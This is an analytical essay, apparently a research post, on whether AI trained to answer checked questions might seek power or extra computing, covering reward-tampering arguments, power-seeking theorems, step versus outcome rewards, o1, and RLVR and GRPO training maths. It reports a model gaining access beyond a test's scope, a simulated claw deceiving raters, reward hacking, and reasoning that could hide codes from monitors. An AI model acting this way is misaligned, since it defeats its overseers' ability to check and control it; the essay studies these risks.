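5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably achieve it.
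6. An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen discusses how several of these assumptions could fail. The third is doubtful for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because it would have to make a strange leap to suspect that a computer somewhere has a memory cell recording its wins. A short horizon undermines the fourth, because the experiment takes up more of the time the agent cares about. BoMAI's sealed room is an attempt to make the fifth fail. But Cohen expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead in the real world, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 39% or more. The figure comes from adding up personal estimates, including one of how likely Switzerland was to pass a suitable law, so it deserves much less weight than the argument.

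The main objection is to the goal condition, because a system trained by reinforcement learning may never try to get reward. A chess program, for example, can succeed by trying to win rather than by trying to get reward. Cohen accepts this for chess but not in general. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each, can only do well by working out what raises the score and then doing that. Cohen thinks an agent that has learned this strategy would try it elsewhere too. The objectors replied that people manage new games by adjusting their existing ideas of what counts as success. They also pointed out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen answered that many human drives are innate and never came from reward.

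The video-game example shows that some tasks require a system to look for the source of its score, but the example applies only if the agent sees the score as it goes along. A language model that never sees its score can't run the experiment with the button. If it aims to please a grader, it must have acquired that aim some other way, and the 2022 argument doesn't establish how likely that is.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

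In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether there is any reason to expect capable agents to seek power, beyond our habit of imagining machines as people. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states, each with a reward. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

In a small example that shows how the proof works, an agent stands before two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where it must stay forever. The right door leads to a hallway with two rooms, and the agent can settle in either. Each of the three rooms has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that cares about the long run should go right in two cases out of three. Turner and colleagues define a position's power, roughly, as the reward an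 agent could get from it by playing perfectly, averaged over many possible reward functions. The single room has a power of 1/2, and the hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

The theorem doesn't depend on these particular draws. For any rewards that make the left room best, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes going right best. So at least as many reward functions make it best to go right, where there are more options, as to go left. Being shut down is often like entering the single room, so in many such worlds most reward functions make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open.

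This does answer the charge that the worry is pure projection, but a statement about most reward functions may not hold for a particular one. If the only reward is in the left room, for example, going left is optimal. An oracle's reward is just as specific. If it can earn 1 either by writing 4042 immediately or by seizing a data centre and then writing 4042, an optimal policy may do either. On a harder question, the data centre might improve the oracle's chances, but the reason to seize it would then come from the doubt and price conditions, not from a count of reward functions.

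The theorem is also limited to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left learned ones to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxed this requirement. It finds similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, as long as changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect the choice. But the result still shows only that most parameter settings favour power. Training doesn't pick a setting at random, and the theorems don't rule out a trained network being among the exceptions.

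## 2022 to 2024: from human approval back to correct answers

While theorists worked on these designs, companies were building question-answering systems in a way that seemed to avoid the problem. ChatGPT and its successors got most of their ability from imitating human text. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, a 2023 essay, compares this with board games. Training a program to predict human chess moves does little to make it much better than the people it copies, whereas AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing to win, so nothing in its training held it to the human level. The essay counts a question-answering AI as an agent if it plans how to produce a good answer, such as through a series of web searches, and then carries out the plan. Text prediction doesn't specifically reward this, so the goal condition did not seem to be met.

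The later tuning rewarded human approval rather than truth, and extra computing power does little to make an answer look better. Manipulation was therefore a more natural worry than the pursuit of hardware. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a simulated claw trained on human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and people rewarded it. The paper predicted that much more capable systems trained on approval would exploit such blind spots deliberately and eventually seek power. The influence condition therefore still applied, but few people expected a chat assistant to seek more computing power.

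### Marking the answer or marking the working

Human approval is a poor measure of whether mathematics is correct, so researchers who wanted models to reason well looked for a better training signal. They could reward a model for a correct final answer or judge each step of its reasoning.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers with training on worked solutions. They used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers, and trained versions of the same language model in different ways. One version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended with the right number, and repeated the process. Another learned to copy complete solutions written by people. Their error rates on new problems were nearly the same, at 23.5% for the version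 trained on answers and 22.3% for the version trained on worked solutions.

The two models differed in their working. Among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers and 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

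Uesato and colleagues also trained a separate judge to predict, after each step, whether a solution would reach the right answer. Although the judge was trained only on final-answer labels, it agreed with those labels just 77% of the time and with human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they trained the model on the judge's scores instead of on final answers alone, the share of right answers with faulty working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that mathematics is a favourable case because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, and that in other subjects bad behaviour may be the easiest way to get a good score.

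In the paper's safety argument for step-by-step feedback, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own, an action earns nothing from its effect on later ratings. One of the experiments treated each reasoning step as a separate episode, which shortens the horizon much as BoMAI's sealed room does, but to a single step. A step that obtained a faster computer would get no credit for the better steps that followed.

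The protection depends on judges who understand each step and would not approve of the computer for its own sake. These requirements can be hard to meet. A program can measure a new chip's area and power consumption, but judging each decision in its design takes an expert.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger comparison at OpenAI, using a harder collection of problems called MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and training used the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. The researchers trained one judge on these labels and another on whether the final answers were right. The step judge estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give the whole solution a low score.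 For example, a solution whose three steps get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 scores 0.29.

Each judge then picked the best of many attempts at a problem, and a program checked the final answer. The step judge's choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. Its choices were also right on 72.9% of more than 200 questions from exams too recent for the model to have seen, compared with 63.8% for the judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The comparison was unfair because the two judges had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, and step feedback again did better.

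Lightman and colleagues called step feedback "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safety measures often make a system less capable, but this one seemed to improve performance. However, the model that wrote the solutions was never trained against either judge, so it could not have learned to exploit a judge's errors. The judges only had to choose among ordinary attempts, which is easier than scoring accurately when a model is being trained to get high scores from them.

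*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) later made this objection, arguing that a learned step judge brings back the gaming that program-checked answers were meant to remove. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step judges also typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. Human labels are expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute in which the model continues many times from a given step, and the step counts as good if a large share of the continuations reach the right answer.

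This substitute needs few resources, but it undoes much of the safety argument because training now rewards a step for whatever it makes possible later. Getting a faster computer, for example, would score well if it led to more right answers.

### What OpenAI said about o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong US high-school mathematicians, the earlier GPT-4o averaged 1.8 right answers (12%) and o1 averaged 11.1 (74%). Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%.

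The announcement also included two charts of o1's accuracy on this exam, one against the computing used in training and the other against the computing used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both, with computing on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance to the right multiplies the amount by the same factor. Roughly, then,

accuracy = a + b ln c,

where c is the amount of computing and a and b are constants. Each doubling of c adds about the same number of points. Going from one answer to 64 takes six doublings and gained nine points, or about 1.5 points per doubling.

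The curve has to flatten before 100%, but until then it meets the doubt condition, because more computing would still help. Its shape also affects the price condition. One more unit of computing is worth b/c, so a system that lost p of its own reward for each unit would stop at c = b/p. Halving p would double the amount of computing it used, whereas with the earlier error curve, 0.1/c, p would have to fall to a quarter to have the same effect. But OpenAI, not o1, chose how many answers to sample and paid for the computing.

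OpenAI disclosed very little about what the training rewarded. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers suspected OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step examples produced by people, as in the 2023 work. Others guessed that the training simply rewarded right answers. Nobody outside the company knew which guess was correct during the argument that followed.

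OpenAI said it did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users, because it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of, say, manipulation. It showed users only a summary. In the system card, a document on safety tests published the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that whether such text accurately reflects a model's thinking was an open research question. It also reported that o1-preview, an early version, got past a broken hacking exercise by gaining access to more of the test system, and said this reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

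### Two arguments against the new training

The alignment researcher Abram Demski published *o1 is a bad idea* in November 2024. Demski first says that AI had gone better than expected in one way, because language models have absorbed ordinary human concepts. Asked for a plan to make paperclips, GPT-4 does not suggest converting the Solar System into them. But its concepts are only rough copies of ours. Image-recognition systems work well on ordinary photographs but fail on pictures altered to fool them, and Demski expects a model's idea of what people value to be similarly fragile under heavy optimisation. Reinforcement learning applies that kind of optimisation, so the more a model's ability comes from it, the more important it is to specify the reward exactly right.

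Demski also argues that this training makes a model's reasoning harder to read. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, the text helps because of what it means, at least in a weak sense, since nobody trained the model to prompt itself cleverly. o1's training, as Demski understood it, rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. That may be sounder reasoning, but it may also be odd phrasing that happens to steer the network well, or eventually a private language. Demski quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that you can tell reinforcement learning is done properly when models stop reasoning in English. OpenAI's decision not to train the chain of thought to look good doesn't solve this problem, because the reward for the answer causes it.

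*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* appeared in December 2024, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Its author had written the 2023 essay on imitation and now argued that its reassurances no longer held:

1. A model that imitates people is under little pressure to surpass them.
2. It also has little reason to plan ahead, because it learns to predict one token at a time.
3. Reinforcement learning on hard problems scores the result of a whole chain of reasoning, so it rewards early text that sets up later success. That is planning.
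4. The text only has to lead to the right result, so it may stop representing the real reasoning. Even if developers require it to look logical, logical-looking words can carry hidden information.
5. Solving problems, unlike imitation, has no natural stopping point at the human level.

The author concludes that models are now much more likely to develop abilities that nobody intended.

The third premise is less distinctive than it looks. A commenter pointed out that training on human approval also rewards whole answers, and the author was comfortable with that kind of training. The author replied that planning helps with solving complex problems but not with writing something a user will like. This seems reasonable, but it means the danger depends on how much planning the tasks require, and a short multiplication requires hardly any.

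Both posts support only part of the classical argument. They give reasons to expect the goal condition to hold more often, and the December post suggests that a model might learn to look further ahead within an episode. Neither post explains how a model would get more computing power or why taking it would be worth the risk.

### Replies about readable reasoning and limited goals

Some commenters thought o1 might improve safety. They compared two equally capable systems, one with a very powerful network that answers at once and one with a weaker network that writes out its reasoning at length. The second does more of its work in words, so people have a better chance of noticing a bad plan. The December post's author objected that this comparison takes the level of ability for granted, when the priority should be to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all. Another commenter doubted that the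 work is done in the words, and compared a chain of thought to a projection of hidden computation that remains as opaque as before.

Both sides wanted the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer. One proposal was to have another model paraphrase the reasoning as it goes along, to keep the meaning but remove any code hidden in the exact wording. This requires a paraphraser that varies the wording enough and that the reasoning can't manipulate. Rewarding a model for writing understandable steps would not be enough, because those steps could still contain a code.

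A commenter named Seth replied to the December post that the usual fears were "not fully in play", because the models were learning to answer questions correctly, not to achieve things in the world. Under Demski's post, someone made a similar point about a cancer cure, saying that a model that answers "kill all humans" gets no reward because the answer is wrong. This argument addresses absurd answers but not the Riemann AI, because the danger there didn't come from the answer.

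A longer exchange under Demski's post was about how far an instrumental goal would extend. One commenter expected such goals to stay close to the training task unless training rewarded a wider search for power. Chess programs, for example, became superhuman long ago and play hard for material and position, but only on the board. The reply was that language models affect far more of the real world than chess pieces do, so a comparable skill at getting ahead in "the LLM world" could be dangerous. That is a fair point about reach, but it doesn't show that training on answers would give a language model a comparable drive.

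Seth also did not expect language models to remain systems that only answer questions. People want a system that does their work, and turning a model that answers well into an agent takes little more than a prompt telling it to pursue a goal with the tools provided.

### Predictions that later models could test

Researchers would be able to test several of these disagreements. If training on answers produces private codes, a model should do worse when someone rewords its reasoning without changing the meaning. If instrumental goals stay local, a model trained only on answers should not seek extra computing power or access, even when it has tools and the permitted route to an answer is blocked. The December post implies that models should exceed human ability on problems with checkable answers.

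One commenter under Demski's post ranked model designs, from those that reason in ordinary language to those that pass themselves strings of numbers instead of words. The commenter predicted that each step away from language would make models more capable and less safe, and expected companies to take those steps anyway and find reasons to call each one safe.

Evidence about a model's values was harder to define. In the comments, Demski doubted that GPT-4 was coherent enough for a sharp distinction between honestly trying to answer a question and trying to make an answer look good. Demski expected the distinction to matter more as models became more capable.

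## Early 2025: how training on checked answers works and how far it matches the oracle's reward

OpenAI kept o1's training secret, but other developers published theirs. In November 2024, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and explained the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in Nature. By March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was describing RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

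### A program in place of the reward model

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF training procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the other half were instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words.

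Training maximised the average of

v − β × KL,

where v is the checker's 10 or 0 and KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets how much that movement costs. Researchers include this term because a model that moves too far can get worse at everything else, and Lambert and colleagues saw this happen when they set β low.

The gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's result, which gave worse results than using the checker alone.

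### One training step

Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second large network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation because it replaces that network's estimate with the average score of several attempts at the same question. In DeepSeekMath, a learned reward model still gave the scores. DeepSeek used programs to score R1's mathematics and code.

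Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 47 × 86, and two of them end on 4042. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO then works out an advantage for each attempt:

A = (r − mean) / std,

where r is the attempt's own reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Here the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

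Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits how much any one step can change. With a limit of 20%, for example, if a token in a right attempt had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 brings no further benefit.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt first gives 47 × 6 = 272 and then changes it to 282, training reinforces the mistake as well as the correction. Training still works because, over thousands of groups, mistakes appear more often in wrong attempts and corrections more often in correct ones.

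The size of the push depends on how rare success is:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as in *AgentMath* (2025). *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only questions with at least one success and one failure.

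Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the reward. If a right answer earned 10 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger, and the advantages would stay the same. Under GRPO, raising the reward for correctness therefore has an effect only if the reward includes another component, such as a penalty for length.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two models, of which R1-Zero is the purer experiment, because it started from a network that had learned only to predict text and went through reinforcement learning without the usual tuning on worked examples. A program rewarded it for mathematical answers that matched stored ones and for code that passed tests. It got a second, equally weighted reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for these tasks because it had found that such models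 are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, considerably above the average human competitor's score. R1-Zero's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

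R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, which made performance slightly worse. This is only weak support for Demski's warning that rewarding answers would pull reasoning away from ordinary language, because a bilingual reader can still follow a mixture of English and Chinese, unlike a private code.

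R1 also had a later training stage that used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics test, according to a summary by Nature Asia. R1 was rewarded partly for answers that passed a check and partly for predicted human approval, so R1-Zero is the better comparison with the classical oracle.

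### Does the training add ability?

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's new habits as strategies the model had developed by itself. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

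1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt. Its average success rate is 2% with one attempt at each problem and 92% with 128. If training raises its chance to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, the average rises to 45% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 128.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported that reinforcement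 learning made the most common answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k. By contrast, training the smaller models in Yue and colleagues' study to copy a stronger model's reasoning let them solve more problems.

One possible explanation is that base models guess well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if another model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

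Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Tülu 3 formula.) With large groups, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average whenever α is greater than β. If half the attempts are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average advantage is +0.70 for sound reasoning and −0.70 for unsound reasoning. The condition α > β is reasonable for arithmetic. But if some shortcut produced accepted answers more reliably than sound reasoning did, the signs would reverse and the same algorithm would reinforce the shortcut.

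Guessing doesn't explain everything. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. Their programming results showed the same crossover, and guessing rarely produces a program that passes a whole set of tests. Better reasoning on average doesn't mean that the written reasoning produces the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the model's answer changes. It concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

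Other replies questioned the training rather than the measure. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles after training a small model for much longer. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether the base model could have found the same answers with more attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of around 1/8, and a model with that rate is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, but it still concentrates the model on a few approaches, and the model can lose the ability to solve other problems. In their run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems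 raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Early in the same run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The overall figure hid these gains because the model stopped solving a greater number of other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so they instead gave each wrong attempt a score of −1 without comparing it with the others, and the model learned to avoid what had failed.

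*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) made the question more precise with an artificial task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small models to do each operation almost perfectly but never showed them a combination of the two. None of the models solved any of 150 test combinations in 64 attempts at each.

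GRPO did not improve two of these models. The third, from Google's Gemma family, went from zero to 48%. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once before the training, and those few successes were enough for GRPO to start working. Another of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, was first given 100 worked combinations. GRPO then raised its single-attempt accuracy from 6% to 45%, and the share of problems it could solve within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%. For practical purposes this looks like a new ability, although it grew from successes the model could already produce occasionally.

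Results from late 2026 are still mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and finds that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But in another experiment, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The engineers cancelled a longer run because of this, though they accepted that a different training recipe might have worked. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites work that matched the results of this training by sampling more cleverly from the base model, without further training.

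In these experiments, most of the improvement is sharpening. New ability appears when the model succeeds at least occasionally, or when the algorithm can learn from failure. The models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't set a limit on what the largest developers can achieve with far more computing power.

Sharpening would be less reassuring about the oracle argument than it sounds. A model trained on much of the web has seen text about renting servers, stealing passwords and using exam answer keys. If it tried something like this in one of every thousand attempts, a run the size of R1-Zero's would contain more than 5,000 examples. Training would make the behavior more common wherever it raised the score, without having to create it.

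### The oracle's reward, condition by condition

R1-Zero's reward for mathematics is very close to the one early writers on oracle AI imagined. Apart from a minor formatting requirement, it depends only on whether the answer is right, regardless of whether anyone likes it.

The influence condition mostly fails. The stored answer to 47 × 86 was 4042 before the model wrote anything, and the model can't change it by giving another number. As in a counterfactual oracle's erased rounds, no person reads the answer before the program scores it, so the model can't raise its reward by frightening or flattering a reader. It also can't raise its reward by getting people to ask easier questions, because the developers choose the questions from a fixed collection. The remaining target is the checker, which can reward wrong work if it is flawed.

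The outcome is in doubt whenever the questions are hard. R1-Zero failed about five out of six attempts at AIME problems at the start of training and still failed more than one in five at the end. Using 16 answers per problem raised the score, so more computing still helped. GRPO learns only from questions on which some attempts succeed and others fail, so it favors questions whose outcome is in doubt.

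This also weakens Bostrom's worry about endless rechecking. Suppose a model gets a question wrong once in a million attempts. About 16 in every million groups of 16 attempts will contain a failure, and all the other groups will give an advantage of zero. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the model recheck such an answer, so a model that kept rechecking would have to acquire the habit in some other way.

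The horizon is a single episode. An R1-Zero episode ended when the model gave its answer or reached a cap of 32,768 tokens, which DeepSeek doubled late in training. A data centre that was ready next week could not raise the score on the current question. If an attempt left something useful for later attempts, such as notes on a shared disk, GRPO would give it no credit for their success. The training signal is therefore limited to the current episode in much the same way as BoMAI, but without the sealed room. The trained network may not share this limit.

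The reward usually doesn't account for how much computation a model uses. R1-Zero earned the same reward for a right answer after 300 tokens as after 30,000. A model can use any number of tokens up to the cap without losing reward, and none beyond it. Tülu 3 received a penalty of 10 for attempts that reached the cap before finishing, but length within the cap didn't affect its reward either.

The KL term penalises unusual behaviour, not computing. Suppose training makes a model almost certain to give an output that originally had a probability of one in a thousand. The KL is then about 6.9. With β at 0.05, one of the values that Lambert and colleagues tried, the penalty is 0.35 against a reward of 10, which would hardly discourage a strategy that works. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave the term out so that the model explores more freely.

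The resources a model can acquire depend on its tools. When R1-Zero worked on a mathematics problem, it could only write text, so the only extra resource available was more reasoning, up to the cap. Whether that counts as seeking computing power is a separate question. Programming tasks give a model slightly more reach, because the checker runs the program it writes, and a program can do more than a numerical answer can. A model that can run commands while it works may be able to start more processes or find other machines. The reward is still 1 or 0, but the same reward that was harmless when the model could only write text could favour taking over a server if the server were within reach and helped with the answer.

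The remaining condition is the goal condition, and R1-Zero's training has the same ambiguity there as CoinRun's. A model with only good mathematical habits and a model that chose its outputs to get the reward could both score 77.9% on the AIME. The scores don't distinguish the two, because nothing either model could write in answer to a mathematics problem would have brought in another processor.

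## 2025 to 2026: whether longer reasoning is a way of seeking computing power

The only extra resource R1-Zero could use was more reasoning, and its attempts lengthened steadily during training to thousands of tokens. At step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length cap to 65,536 tokens, both the average length and the score jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time", and attributes the growth to the model's own adaptation, since nobody had told it to write more.

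The network runs once for every token it writes, so an attempt ten times as long uses at least ten times the computing power. To someone who knows the oracle argument, longer reasoning looks like a small case of the seeking of computing power that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

The jump at step 8,200 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An attempt that hit the old cap before reaching an answer earned no reward for accuracy. Under the new cap, some of those attempts could finish, which would raise both the average length and the score even if the model's behavior hadn't changed. The jump does suggest that more computing within an episode still helped, as the doubt condition requires, but DeepSeek raised the cap, not the model.

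### How the training formula affects length

There is a duller explanation for the growth, which lies in a detail of GRPO. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, but the usual form of the algorithm then divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. For advantages of −1 and +1, the push on each token is:

| Attempt | 1,000 tokens long | 10,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
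| Wrong | −0.001 | −0.0001 |
| Right | +0.001 | +0.0001 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this tends to make wrong answers longer. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, training favours the short ones. Adding another round of "wait, let me check" to a wrong answer therefore reduces the penalty on each token, even if the extra round never leads to a right answer.

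Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular programs for PPO, the older algorithm, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where the division does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

The proposed remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Wrong answers then stopped growing longer, while accuracy held up. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way for 27 hours on eight processors scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, then a record for its size. So at least some of the growth in length that other teams had seen was unnecessary for good results.

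Fatemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about PPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With its common settings, PPO gives the final reward less weight the further a token is from the end of the attempt. If the weight falls by 5% per token, a token 100 places from the end receives only about 0.6% of the reward. The weights add up to about 20 however long the attempt is. Leaving aside the estimates that PPO's second network makes, a penalty of 1 therefore averages 0.02 per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.002 over 10,000, so a longer wrong answer again receives a smaller average penalty per token. They then gave reasoning models a second round of reinforcement learning on a handful of problems that the models could sometimes solve. The models' answers became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy.

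PPO can also discourage long answers. It usually penalises each token for departures from the starting model and adds up the penalties. If the penalty is 0.0005 per token, the total is 0.5 for an attempt of 1,000 tokens and 5 for one of 10,000. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may unintentionally penalise length and may stop answers from growing. GRPO handles the penalty differently and avoids this effect. Two teams could therefore train the same model on the same questions with the same checker, and its reasoning could grow in one case and stay short in the other.

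It is less certain that the division by length explains R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a single unit and doesn't divide by length, although the original version of GRPO does. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers doesn't settle the matter either, because hard questions lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes, even in a model with no bias.

The bias may also affect how much a model writes more than what it learns. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right attempts with training on wrong ones. The length bias should make the first shorten answers and the second lengthen them, which might have distorted the comparison. But repeating the experiment with the unbiased formula produced the same pattern in performance.

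The habits that lengthen the reasoning were present before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to the model that R1-Zero was trained from and found that it already stopped to reconsider. One of its answers includes "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. This resembles the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found.

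### What happens when length has a price

If a model reasons at length because this raises its score, it should write less when there is a penalty for each token, just as the imaginary oracle stopped at ten units of computing once each unit carried a penalty. Developers have a commercial reason to try this, since they pay for every token.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so in training Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in the same month as R1. Its length term compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

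λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

The reward for a right answer includes λ multiplied by an adjustable weight. A wrong answer gets this term only when λ is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. If the attempts range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, λ is +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. Moonshot found that the penalty slowed learning early on, so it trained without it first and added it later.

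The penalty rewards an attempt for being shorter than the others in its group, not for using less computing overall. If every attempt doubled in length, each λ would stay the same.

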